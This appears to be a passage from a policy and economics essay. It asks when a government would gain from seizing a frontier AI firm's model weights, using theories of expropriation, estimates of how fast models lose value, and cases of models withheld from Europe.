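- An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Newer reasoning models use more tokens per answer, and Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their method, which counts the tokens, finds slower declines than earlier work did.
- Zhang and colleagues found that prices adjusted for quality fell by about 70 per cent a year, mostly because new models entered the market and not because firms cut the price of old ones.
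- The median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), but this makes no allowance for quality.

According to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot each released a new model within eight days in July 2026. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 competed with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on coding tests at less than half the price.

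A government that runs its own copy of a model avoids the firm's prices but still pays for chips and electricity, and newer models often need less of both for the same result. UK AISI paid about $85 for one full attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.5. It estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2, a free model that got about as far. The $85 includes Anthropic's profit, so running a copy of Opus 4.5 would cost less than that, though perhaps still more than running GLM-5.2.

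Rankings change faster than prices. In scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, a new model took first place at least six times between August 2025 and April 2026, and every leader came from OpenAI or Google. GPT-5 led for about 15 weeks, but two later models led for only two weeks each, and the average lead lasted about six weeks. Losing first place means little by itself, because some leaders were ahead by less than a point and the uncertainty in each score is several points wide. A government that had copied the leading model in February would have noticed little difference between it and the model that passed it two weeks later.

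Firms keep selling a model long after it has lost the lead. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically announced a model's retirement after 11 months and stopped serving it after 16. By the announcement, the typical frontier model had about a fortieth of its peak share. A government that has the weights can keep running a model after the firm retires it, which matters if the government has spent a year testing and approving a system built on that model. But most other buyers have usually stopped using the model by then.

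### How long a copy beats what is free

The lag between frontier and open-weight models limits how long a copy gives an advantage. If open-weight models trail the frontier by L months on some task, and a government copies a frontier model t months after its release, the copy's lead lasts about L − t months, until an open-weight model matches it. With a lag of six months, a government that copies the model on its release day gets six months of advantage, while one that negotiates for four months first gets two.

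In this sum, L is the lag of future open-weight models. Past lags are only a guide to it, because an open-weight developer may catch up early or stop publishing its weights.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and the free model GLM-5.2 matched it on cyber tasks in mid-June. A government that copied Opus 4.6 for cyber work on the first day would have had a better model than any free one for about four months. If it had waited until mid-May, that advantage would have lasted one month.

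The answer would have been different for other work. CAISI scored both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 at 91 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, so by June the copy offered no advantage on those. On CAISI's private programming test, which asks a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language, Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 42. A government that wanted the copy for that kind of programming would still have had a much better model than it could get for free.

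A copy would often lose its value to the American government sooner than this, because the government can buy from several frontier firms. Narayanan and Kapur count at least three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) whose models perform similarly. If one of them refuses a contract and another accepts, the substitute may be only weeks behind the refusing firm's model. A copy would be worth more to a government that cannot buy from any of those firms, or that refuses to run Chinese models, because its substitute would be further behind.

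### A half-life for model weights

A half-life is a convenient way to describe steady loss of value. If a copy is worth V on the day the model comes out and its value halves every h months, then after m months it is worth

V × 0.5^(m/h)

With a half-life of three months, a copy has half its original value after three months, a quarter after six and a sixteenth after a year. The table applies the formula to the market measures above.

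| What loses value | Half-life | Left after six months | Left after a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens used for programming | 9 weeks | 13% | 2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Share of all spending on OpenRouter | 12 weeks | 22% | 5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Cost of a fixed test score, if it falls tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 32% | 10% | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost of a fixed test score, if it falls fivefold a year | 5.2 months | 45% | 20% | Gundlach and colleagues |
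| Price adjusted for quality | 6.9 months | 55% | 30% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Share of tokens used for role-play | 7 months | 55% | 30% | Zhang and colleagues |

The half-life, h, also determines a copy's total value over its life. Adding up the shrinking monthly benefits gives the initial monthly benefit multiplied by h / ln 2, or about 1.44h, with h in months. A copy is therefore worth a little over four months of benefit at the initial rate if the half-life is three months, and about ten if it is seven. Any percentage error in h produces the same percentage error in the estimated value of the copy.

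The estimate of h is very uncertain because the figures come from commercial buyers, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually quick to switch. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with tested, integrated systems to switch more slowly, and a military that has to approve each new model for classified networks is probably slower still.

A model's share of spending can also fall while the model remains just as useful. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year. The typical frontier model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 per cent less than before, although by other measures the fall was as large as 78 per cent. A government with a fixed amount of routine work might lose very little in a year, but one competing with a rival that keeps upgrading should expect losses closer to those in the top rows of the table.

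The formula also never reaches zero, although a copy has no relative value once a free model does the same job as well and as cheaply. It is better to apply the formula separately to each use, and only until that happens. For work that depends on the frontier, a half-life of two to seven months seems reasonable, but there is no strong evidence for any single figure in that range. The copy would stop losing value if rival models stopped improving.

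Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the ability a firm carries from one model to the next falls by roughly 40 to 50 per cent a year, a half-life of 12 to 17 months. The firm's knowledge of how to make models therefore lasts about five times as long as any one model's lead, and a copy of the weights gives the government little of that knowledge.

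## When does taking the weights pay?

A government gains from taking a copy of a model's weights when the copy is worth more to it than the later models it would lose. A patient government is usually better off not taking one, because a copy stays ahead of free models for months, while a firm can go on supplying better models for years. A government may gain if it cares little about the future, or if the firm refuses to sell much of what the government wants. It also gains if it can seize a firm's model and still get the next one.

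### What holds a government back

Thomas and Worrall (1994) explain why a government might leave a valuable investment alone even when no court can prevent a seizure. In their model, a company and a government deal with each other repeatedly, with no final date. In each period, the company invests, and output depends on the size of the investment and on luck, such as the world price of the product. The government then decides how much of the output to keep. It has agreed to a certain share, but it can keep everything. If it does, the company never invests again, and the government earns nothing more because it cannot run the project alone.

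The missing final date matters because the government would seize the output in any period that both sides knew was the last, so the company would not invest in that period. The government would then have nothing to lose by seizing the output one period earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every period before that.

With no last period, the government keeps its word as long as

t + δV ≥ r

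Here t is the government's agreed share today, r is the whole output, and V is the value, next period, of everything the government expects to receive from then on. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the government gives to a benefit one period from now compared with the same benefit today. With a yearly δ of 0.9, a government values $100 next year as much as $90 now. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each side keeps it only because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

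Thomas and Worrall work through an example in which good and bad years are equally likely. An investment of 1 produces 4 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, so it earns an average profit of 1 a year. The company can give the government at most 2 in each good year without losing money on average. In a good year, the government can accept the 2 and collect an average of 1 in every later year, or it can seize all 4 and end the relationship. If δ is below two thirds, seizing the 4 is worth more to the government, and the company has to invest less so that there is less to seize. At a δ of 0.625, the most it can safely invest is about 0.83.

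The company can also protect itself by delaying its payments to the government. In the contract that suits it best, it pays nothing at first and promises larger payments later. As those payments draw near, the government has more to lose, so the company can safely invest more. The company's expected return falls over time, much as Vernon predicted.

When Thomas and Worrall's model includes machinery that lasts for several periods, a government that seizes the output gains more, because it also gets whatever value is left in the machines. The gain is smaller if the machines wear out quickly. Model weights resemble machinery that loses value very fast, although they become outdated instead of wearing out.

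The threat of seizure can do harm even if no seizure happens. Eaton and Gersovitz's *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (1982) shows how investors who foresee a seizure change their plans to avoid it. An AI firm that feared losing its weights might keep them off government machines and offer only API access. The government would then have a worse service than if the firm trusted it.

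### When the state can do the work itself

In Thomas and Worrall's model, the government can't run the project without the company, but many governments could. *Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp, 2008) assumes that the government can run the project after seizing it, but less profitably than the firm did. The firm's technical edge then protects its property, because the government would lose the benefit of that edge by seizing the project. The argument doesn't require the firm to be foreign, so it can apply to an American AI firm and the American government.

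Opp asks when a government would seize even if the firm offered it the best possible deal. Suppose the firm invests I in each period and produces Y. The best deal it can offer without losing money is its entire profit, Y − I, in every period. If the government seizes instead, it gets all of Y today. From the next period on it earns ρπ, where π is the profit the firm would make at the most efficient level of investment and ρ is the fraction of that profit the government could make alone. The government accepts the deal if

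(Y − I) / (1 − δ) ≥ Y + δρπ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

Y − I/δ ≥ ρπ

The firm can choose any level of investment, so the question is whether some level satisfies this condition. Opp assumes that output is I^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to investment. No level of investment is then safe once ρ exceeds

δ^(α/(1−α))

With δ at 0.75 and α at 0.7, this threshold is about 51 per cent, so the firm will not invest if the government could make more than that share of the firm's profit by itself. If the government is more patient, with a δ of 0.9, the threshold rises to 78 per cent.

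The threshold falls as α rises, because a larger share of output then goes to cover the cost of investment. When α is 0.7, efficient output is more than three times the profit. A government that seizes the weights gets all of that output, including the part meant to repay the firm's costs, so seizing is much more tempting than it would be if the government gained only the profit.

A government can also lose by becoming more capable. In Opp's example, the firm is somewhat more patient than the government, with a discount factor of 0.85. A government with no ability eventually receives 62 per cent of the efficient profit, because the firm has to pay it not to seize. As its ability grows, it can demand more, until it receives 95 per cent at a ρ of about 0.44. At that point the firm only breaks even. It can't pay more if ρ rises further, so it protects itself by investing less. The government's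 income falls to 81 per cent of the efficient profit as ρ approaches 0.51, and then to 51 per cent when the firm leaves.

For AI, the closest thing to ρ is what the government could do with its substitute. Better free models strengthen the government's position in a price negotiation. They also make the firm's future supply less valuable, so the prospect of losing that supply is a weaker deterrent to taking the weights.

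A government that seizes Opp's gold mine still has the mine, and ρ measures how well it can run it. The analogy is imperfect because a copied model runs well from the first day but falls further behind newer models over time, since the firm's advantage is in making the next one.

Opp says car manufacturers built outdated models in countries where they thought their technology was likely to be stolen. A government that seized such a factory would have got old technology and lost its access to anything newer. An AI firm could likewise install last year's model on a government's machines and serve the current one from its own.

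### Evidence from past expropriations

If a technical edge protects property, we would expect governments to seize low-technology businesses first. Opp (2012), the published version of the article, calls this a "pecking-order of expropriations".

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin collected 563 acts of expropriation in developing countries between 1960 and 1979. He found that mining, oil and utility companies faced a much higher risk than manufacturers. Opp compares this with spending on research and development, which averaged 1.1 per cent of revenue in mining and oil, 0.1 per cent in utilities and 3.3 per cent in manufacturing.

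The order roughly fits the theory, but Opp calls the evidence only "suggestive" and says that, to his knowledge, nobody had done the proper test, comparing industries within each country. His spending figures come from American companies in 2005, decades after the seizures. Mines are also easy targets for other reasons, so their owners would have been exposed to seizure even if research spending made no difference.

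Opp's other example is Bolivia, where Evo Morales, after winning the presidency, announced that the state would take over the gas industry. According to Opp, the government had to abandon the plan in 2006 because it lacked the expertise. This fits the theory more directly than the spending figures do, although it is a single case.

How much a government values the future, its discount factor, also seems to matter. A government that expects to lose office soon has less reason to care about future investment. Opp cites research by Li, who used Kobrin's data and found more expropriations where governments changed often. Opp also notes that expropriations happened almost entirely after changes of regime, a pattern that a shift in technical ability would not explain.

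These records all concern businesses that a government took from their owners. None involves an asset the owner could keep using afterwards, so they are indirect evidence about model weights.

### The calculation for a copied model

A simple calculation shows how the same reasoning applies to weights. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose using the best model is worth 1 to a government each month, whichever model that is, and the firm charges p. A copy keeps a share d of its value from one month to the next, so after t months it is worth d^t. The government's substitute is free and trails the frontier by L months, so it is worth d^L, the same as a copy that is L months old.

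If the government takes the copy, it benefits only for as long as the copy is better than the substitute. The gain is the sum, over months 0 to L − 1, of

δ^t (d^t − d^L)

In return, it gives up the firm's future models. Each month, buying would have brought it 1 − p, and it now has to manage with d^L. If the firm never supplies it again, the total loss is

(1 − p − d^L) / (1 − δ)

Suppose the price is 0.3, the monthly discount factor is 0.98, and the half-life and the lag are both six months. Then d is about 0.89, and the substitute is worth 0.5. After discounting, the copy is worth 0.5 more than the substitute in the first month, 0.38 more in the second, and 0.06 more in the sixth. These gains add up to 1.5. The government also loses 0.2 a month forever, which comes to 10 after discounting, more than six times what it gains.

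A half-life of six months is towards the slow end of those measured on software markets, and the lag is within the three to ten months that evaluators have found for open-weight models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that firms recoup a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. This also suggests a short half-life.

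The half-life, the lag and the discount factor vary in the table, while the price stays at 0.3. The last column shows the highest price the firm could charge before taking the weights became the better choice for the government.

| Half-life and lag | Monthly discount factor | Gain from copy | Loss of supply | Highest safe price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.98 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.47 |
| 60 months | 0.98 | 9.7 | 10 | 0.31 |
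| 120 months | 0.98 | 14.5 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 6 months | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.26 |

If models kept their value ten times as long, and free models took ten times as long to catch up, the gain would rise to 9.7, almost equal to the loss. At 120 months, the government would do better to take the copy. Mines last even longer, which helps explain why a government might seize a copper mine but hesitate to seize a model.

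A short-sighted government takes the copy even when the copy loses value quickly. With a monthly discount factor of 0.8, the gain is 1.2 and the loss is only 1.0. But such a government is extremely impatient. It values $100 a year from now at about $7 today, compared with $78 at a discount factor of 0.98. The gain equals the loss at a factor of about 0.84, which makes the same $100 worth roughly $12 today. A government that expected to fall within months might be this impatient, but one with a secure term of several years probably would not.

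The firm can also keep an impatient government from taking the copy by charging less. In the last row of the table, cutting the price from 0.30 to 0.26 would be enough. In the older models, the company likewise gives up part of its profit to make the relationship worth keeping.

The calculation leaves out several costs of taking a copy, such as the chips and engineers needed to run it. Compensation alone could cancel most of the gain. If a court set a rent that started at the firm's price of 0.3 and fell with the copy's value, six months' rent would total 1.3, leaving the government with a gain of only 0.2.

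### When the firm refuses some uses

If a firm sells its model for every purpose, the government gains little from taking a copy except saving the fee, because the copy is no better than the model it could have bought. In the six-month example, buying is worth 0.7 a month to the government after the fee. The copy is worth more than that for only the first four months, and less afterwards.

A war or other emergency does not change this much, because a government that urgently needs the best model can buy it.

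If the firm forbids some of the uses the government cares about, the government has less to lose from being cut off, because it already relies on the free model for those uses. Suppose forbidden uses make up a share w of the model's full value to the government, and the price stays at 0.3. The monthly loss then falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.5w. With the other numbers unchanged, taking the copy is worthwhile once w exceeds about a third. At 40 per cent the loss is zero, because the government would do as well with the free model as it does paying for the restricted one.

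A firm's usage rules therefore work like a higher price. They are unlikely to make seizure worthwhile if they affect only a small part of a government's work, but they might if they exclude its most important work. It would be hard to measure how much of the work the rules affect, and officials who want a restriction lifted have a reason to exaggerate. Seizure also gets around the rules only if the copy will do the forbidden work, which may take some retraining if the firm has trained the model to refuse.

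### If the firm comes back

The loss of 10 is based on the firm never dealing with the government again. The firm might instead refuse for a while and then return on the old terms. In the six-month example, the government comes out ahead if the firm returns within eight months, and behind if it stays away for nine or more. So the firm doesn't have to refuse for ever to leave the government worse off, but it does have to hold out for longer than the copy stays useful.

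Thomas and Worrall admit that a permanent refusal is hard to maintain. Once the government has seized the output, both sides have a reason to renegotiate, because they could do better by starting again. Thomas and Worrall also solve a version in which the government expects this and therefore fears the punishment less. In their example, efficient investment then requires a more patient government, with a discount factor of at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. The general pattern of their results still holds.

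A boycott deprives the investor of its only source of income in the country, while an AI firm that refuses to deal with one government can still sell to everyone else. The firm therefore loses less by refusing, although losing a large government's business and goodwill may still hurt it. Whether a government would believe a threat to refuse is a separate question.

### If the government can take every new model

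A government that can take one model may be able to take the next one. In the fictional scenario by jhallard, the American government comes back for the latest version once the first model has fallen behind.

If nothing else changed, a government would gain more from repeated seizure than from buying. In the six-month example, it would get an average of about 0.77 a month without paying if it took a fresh copy every six months, compared with 0.70 if it bought. If it received every new model on release day, it would get the full value of 1.

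This seriously weakens the argument that a government will hold back from taking the weights to protect its access to future models. In older models of expropriation, companies can stop investing in a country that seizes their output. An AI firm cannot easily stop making new AI models, because its other customers are paying for them. It can refuse to hand them over, but a home government with a standing legal power could order it to comply. A foreign government that took a copy from a data centre on its territory would have much more trouble getting the next model.

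Seizures may slow the firm down, however. In jhallard's scenario, the firm delivers a version of the model retrained as the government wanted, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and others have to learn their work. Investors begin to worry about political risk, so the firm has more trouble paying for computing power it has already ordered. Government money comes with security clearances and paperwork. In the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

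Even a short delay in new models could make taking the weights worse than buying. If taking a copy every six months made each new model one month late, the average value would fall from 0.77 to about 0.69, just below the value of buying. A government that got every model on release day could tolerate a delay of about three months. These results assume a price of 0.3. At a higher price, a government would accept longer delays.

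Research on ordinary investment suggests that investors react strongly to the risk of seizure. *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (Akhtaruzzaman, Berg and Hajzler, 2017) found that foreign direct investment was 72 per cent higher when that risk was one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between a country and the average) lower. But the study covers developing countries, and investors there could have put their money elsewhere. Investors in frontier AI have fewer alternatives to the United States, so they might react less.

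The slowdown also depends on how much a firm needs its staff. jhallard contrasts a laboratory that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The government has many ways to pressure a few executives, so repeated seizure could become much more practical if AI takes over most of the research. jhallard suggests that a government might do best to wait until then.

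### If a rival sells an equal model

The calculation so far assumes that the government's only alternative is a free model that trails the frontier. If another firm sells an equally good model at the same price, the government loses nothing when the first firm cuts it off. It can use the copy for about four months, until a purchased model is worth more even after subtracting the fee, and then buy from the rival.

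The market for frontier models looks somewhat like this. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier (2026) describes the models as basically commodities. Rivals might even welcome a dispute between a government and one AI firm. In *Heterogeneity in How Investors Respond to Disputes*, Shim, Jung and Owen (2020) argue that a government's dispute with one investor can look like both an opportunity and a warning to other companies in the same industry. They expect the balance between risk and reward to vary across industries.

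Opp considers whether a government could use the second-best firm as its fallback. He rules this out for an industry with a very large number of equally good runners-up. The government could replace any of them as easily as it replaced the leader, so none would invest. That reasoning doesn't apply well to frontier AI, which has only a few leading firms. Each has already invested for other customers and might welcome a government contract.

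But a rival also makes the copy less useful. When the government can buy an equal model for 0.3, taking the copy saves it only 0.58 in total, or slightly less than two months' fees. A lawsuit or the cost of setting up the model could easily use up that saving. If the seizure also led the rival to charge 5 per cent more from then on, to cover the risk that its own weights might be seized next, the government would lose more in higher fees than it had saved.

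A better free model has a similar effect. If the free model in the six-month example trailed by only three months, it would be worth 0.71, and a price of 0.3 for the firm's model would be slightly too high for the government to buy it. The firm would have to charge less to keep its customer, and a copy would gain the government only about 0.56. If the lag fell to zero, the government would have no reason to buy or take the model. The lag is clearly longer for hacking, but it may already be close to zero for some ordinary work. Francis (2026), writing in *Palladium* magazine, puts Kimi K3 roughly level with Anthropic's Fable on benchmarks.

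A government with several willing suppliers therefore risks little by taking one firm's weights, but also gains little. It has a stronger reason to take them when one firm is well ahead at something important and will not sell its model for that use.

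## Can a firm use its next model as leverage?

Manufacturers have long bargained with host governments by threatening to withhold new investment. An AI firm could similarly threaten to withhold its next model, since it is always working on a better one. The threat is fairly strong against a foreign state with few other suppliers, but much weaker against the American government, which can buy from several leading firms and can stop any of them from leaving the country.

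### Staged investment

Gabriel (1972), in *The investment in the LDC*, described a foreign investment in a less developed country as an "asset with a fixed maturity", like a bond that will fall due. Thomas and Worrall cite Gabriel's earlier work for the idea that a company can delay that maturity by continuing to innovate. A company can also spread its operation over several countries, use technology that is hard to run without its help, or hold back a crucial investment.

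Some chemical and petrochemical companies held back investments in this way by building in stages, a practice the political scientist Theodore Moran described in 1985. Building in stages cost more, but the extra cost was in effect an insurance premium.

Oil companies did something similar in Canada. In 1981 Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project after oil prices fell and the government brought in the National Energy Program, which aimed to increase Canadian control of the industry. When Imperial resumed the project, it split the investment into six stages. An executive told a researcher the company wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there".

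According to Eden and colleagues, the foreign oil companies defeated Canada's programme by cancelling new investments, moving drilling rigs abroad and enlisting the American government's help. An AI firm in a dispute with Washington can't count on being able to move its equipment abroad or on having that government's support.

Eden and colleagues also cite a study of the Mexican car industry in which bargaining power shifted in the opposite direction from the one Vernon predicted. The government was strongest before the foreign carmakers arrived, because they wanted access to the Mexican market. The carmakers' position improved once they had close ties to local suppliers and dealers, and the promise of further technology kept Mexico dependent on them.

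An AI firm's product already comes in stages, as successive models, but the firm has less control over their timing than a petrochemical company, which could leave its next plant unbuilt until talks with the government ended. An AI firm has to keep releasing models to its other customers, so in practice it can only withhold them from the government.

### The argument for AI firms

jhallard makes the case for AI firms' leverage by imagining a government that escalates its demands. It starts by forcing a firm to give it access to an existing model, then tries to direct how the firm trains its models, and finally takes control of the company. By the time the first model is outdated and the government has to come back, the firm has kept its business customers, and its more ideological employees have begun to prepare for the next dispute.

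In this scenario, the firm slows down without any announced boycott and before anyone resigns, because its staff stop working late and communicate more formally. jhallard says that a surprising share of the core researchers at leading firms already have more than $10 million, so higher pay would do little to keep them.

This makes the slowdown more believable to the government than an ordinary threat. Officials may doubt that a chief executive would turn down a large contract, but the slowdown doesn't depend on him keeping his word. It is also harder to use in bargaining, because the firm can't promise that its researchers will return to their old habits if the government backs down.

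jhallard's argument depends on an assumption about the rest of the industry. The essay sorts firms by how capable they are and how willing they are to do what the government wants, and assumes that no firm starts out both at the frontier and fully willing. "If someone did, the game collapses", jhallard writes.

### Whether a rival would supply the government

The number of firms near the frontier can change quickly. In early 2026, jhallard cited Meta as a company that had hired top researchers at enormous cost and still not caught up. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Wonder in October and said it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. Meta published no benchmarks to support this. If Meta's claim is right, the government has another possible supplier.

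Even a less capable rival can weaken a firm's position. Opp considers an auction in which companies bid for the right to run a project. The best company wins, but it only has to offer slightly more than the second-best could afford. The smaller the gap between the two companies, the more of the profit goes to the government.

In the earlier six-month example, the best model is worth 1 a month to the government and costs 0.3. Suppose the only willing rival is always one month behind. If the government takes the leading firm's weights and never receives another of its models, it gains about 1.0 from the copy but loses about 5.5 by having to rely on the rival's slightly older models from then on. A one-month lead should therefore be enough for the threat to deter the government.

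But the leading firms overtake one another. If the firm is a month ahead only a third of the time, and level with its rival otherwise, the government loses about 1.8. If it is only a week ahead at those times, the loss is about 0.4, less than the roughly 0.6 the copy is worth. A firm's next model therefore gives it real leverage if the firm is regularly several weeks ahead at something the government cares about, but a brief lead on a general benchmark gives it very little.

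Free models also limit the threat. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that no single American firm still controlled capable reasoning models after January 2025, when the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. For several kinds of user, the release shortened the advantage America could gain by withholding its own models.

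### Whether the government would believe the threat

A firm that refuses a government contract loses the revenue and may also frighten its investors, and a loss of their confidence would be harder to survive than the loss of one contract. jhallard puts the leading firms' valuations at around 25 times their revenue, and their commitments to buy computing power at billions or tens of billions of dollars.

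The firm may not lose much in fees by refusing. With no rival, it has to stay away for about nine months, but the government would have used its copy for the first four anyway. The refusal therefore costs the firm about five months' fees, or 1.5. Each further copy would cost it about four months' fees, or 1.2, so refusing is worthwhile if it prevents two more copies. But once the government offers to pay again, the firm can collect the money immediately, while the benefit of holding out is distant and uncertain.

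The government's power to order a model that does not exist yet is legally doubtful, but the firm loses this protection once it finishes the model and puts it on sale. The government can then demand the same product that other customers buy. It might also get some use of the model through a contractor, unless the firm watches its customers closely.

A government also has less reason to give way once the other side has carried out its threat. Thomas and Worrall give the example of the Hickenlooper Amendment of 1962, which required the US president to suspend aid to countries that took American property and failed to meet their obligations within six months. The United States used it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka (then Ceylon), which had nationalised the facilities of three American oil companies. Having already lost the aid, the Sri Lankan government responded by nationalising nearly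 all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities. An AI firm would do better to withhold one model and offer the next on agreed terms, because a government that expects nothing more has no reason to hold back.

### Whether the firm could leave the country

Redwood Research argues that American AI firms cannot use the threat of relocation as leverage, although some have tried it in the past to resist regulation. A firm that wanted to escape American control would have to move its chips, staff, money and know-how abroad. The president's powers over exports and payments would cover the move. Sending controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if the firm sends them to itself.

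The firm also could not leave quietly, because a leading AI firm would need to move millions of chips, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time.

A firm could abandon its American assets and start again, but Redwood Research thinks it would lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could threaten to cut off foreign chipmakers from American equipment and software unless they stopped supplying the firm, and any bank that wanted to do business in America would have to avoid the firm.

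European governments have shown some interest in hosting an AI firm. Abdullahi (2026), in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, reported that Austria proposed hosting Anthropic in Europe in June, soon after the American export directive. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, granted that Europe's legal stability had begun to look attractive, but doubted that it could make up for America's advantage in computing power. Redwood Research expects that the United States would also block a move to an ally.

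These arguments are persuasive about companies but less so about people. Redwood Research concedes that the government probably couldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but doubts that they could compete with American firms using only what they remembered. Their departure could still slow the firm they left, which is the danger jhallard describes.

An AI firm can stay in the country and still refuse to supply its government, but it remains exposed to retaliation. jhallard suggests that officials could press chip suppliers to serve more cooperative firms first, delay researchers' visas or write rules that burden the firm that refused. Such measures hurt the firm more easily than they improve anyone else's models.

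A foreign government has far fewer ways to retaliate if the firm refuses to sell it the next model, because the firm's staff and most of its computing power are beyond that government's reach. But some of this leverage belongs to the US government, which can forbid the sale or press the firm to make it.

### Why firms rarely refuse together

Opp shows that companies can protect one another by agreeing to punish a government jointly. A government that could run one industry nearly as well as the firm that owns it, but not a second, more technical one, would normally seize only the first. If the technical firm would leave in response, the government would have to weigh the loss of both. The protection grows as more firms join, but it is weak if the technical ones make up only a small part of the economy.

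Opp also explains why the technical firm would probably stay. It still has a profitable business after the seizure, and since the government chose not to take that business at the same time, the firm has little reason to expect a later seizure. Leaving would only cost it money, so the risk of losing the firm will not deter a government that foresees this.

The agreement is more believable if something ties the firms together. A conglomerate that owns both businesses can withdraw both. Looser associations such as chambers of commerce may help, and Opp cites research that medieval merchant guilds did this. International lenders have a stronger tool in cross-default clauses, which put a borrower that defaults on one loan in default on others. Thomas and Worrall note that foreign direct investors have no such protection and usually can't expect concrete support from other companies.

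AI firms would find it even harder to punish a government jointly than the firms in Opp's example would. Opp's technical firm gains nothing when its neighbour is seized, whereas a rival AI firm may win the contract. In the earlier example, the government would lose about 10 if all the leading firms refused to sell, but nothing if one equally good firm still sold. Each firm therefore gains most from selling when all the others refuse.

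Antitrust law is another obstacle, because American courts can treat an agreement among competitors not to sell as illegal even when the customer is a government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), private lawyers in Washington, D.C. had stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott broke the law. AI firms that jointly refused to help with autonomous weapons could argue that, unlike the lawyers, who wanted more money, they were making a political protest, but they would be taking a serious legal risk. They could still lobby the government together, or each decide separately to refuse.

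A firm can also seek allies other than its rivals. Chile paid Anaconda nothing for its copper mines but gave Kennecott, an American competitor, nearly full compensation. Eden and colleagues credit the alliances Kennecott had built in Chile and abroad. An AI firm's investors, cloud providers and large customers might likewise defend it more readily than its competitors would.

### Models withheld from Europe

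In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, because it found European regulation too unpredictable. In September it published the weights of such models as part of Llama 3.2, but the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models.

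Google also kept some AI products out of Europe at first. It launched its AI-written search summaries in America in May 2024 and began extending them to more than 100 countries, but not to Europe, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. CEPA says many European policymakers believed American companies were delaying products to undermine the EU's new rules. The companies said they were only being careful, and cited laws on data protection, digital markets and AI.

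The most systematic evidence supports the companies' explanation, at least in part. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 language models. Figueiredo (2026) reports that 11 per cent were released late or not at all in the EU, compared with 7 per cent in Britain. Most of the regulatory delays came from the EU's data protection law, and the researchers found no strong evidence that its AI Act had caused any. The study shows which law caused delays, but a company that held back a model out of caution could also have welcomed the political pressure this created.

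The delays then largely stopped. GovAI found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026. It suggests this was because firms had better legal departments and stronger reasons to sell widely, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applied to language models.

Europe did soften its AI rules, but it is hard to attribute this to the companies' refusals. In November 2025, after many businesses and some governments had asked for simpler rules, the European Commission proposed a law to simplify how the EU applies them. The EU adopted the law, which *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) lists as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in July 2026. By then, new models had been reaching Europe without delay for months.

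Withholding AI tools also did not fully block access to them. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans were turning to virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to reach AI tools blocked in Europe, and that guides to getting around the restrictions on OpenAI's video generator Sora had spread online. An ordinary office might be able to use a withheld model this way, though a military could not run a classified system that way.

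All these cases concern access to a consumer market, so they don't show what would happen if a firm refused to supply a government that wanted a model for its own spies or soldiers.

### Telling leverage from caution

A firm that withholds a model as leverage should release it once the government agrees to what the firm wants. A firm worried about breaking the law should release the model once it understands the law, even if the government has conceded nothing. A firm worried about safety should restrict the model everywhere, including at home, until it has better safeguards or decides that the danger is smaller than it thought.

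By this standard, most of the European delays look like legal caution. They ended after regulators gave clearer guidance and before the new law passed. Meta's refusal in 2024 is harder to classify, because Meta blamed European regulation in general and did so publicly while the EU was still working out how to apply its rules.

Meta's more recent behaviour does not look like a threat to Europe. It has published the weights of a smaller Muse model while keeping its flagship closed, and Constantin reports that Meta has not said what it will do with Muse Wonder. The AI Act gives Meta a small reason to release the weights, because Meta would owe the EU less documentation if it did so under a genuinely open licence.

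Safety seems a better explanation than leverage for why firms released several models only to selected organisations in early 2026. GovAI lists GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind as examples. The restrictions were not aimed at Europe in particular. Anthropic withdrew Mythos and the widely available Fable in June in response to American export controls. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the withdrawal a "wake-up call" in its headline. GovAI now thinks American security concerns may be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

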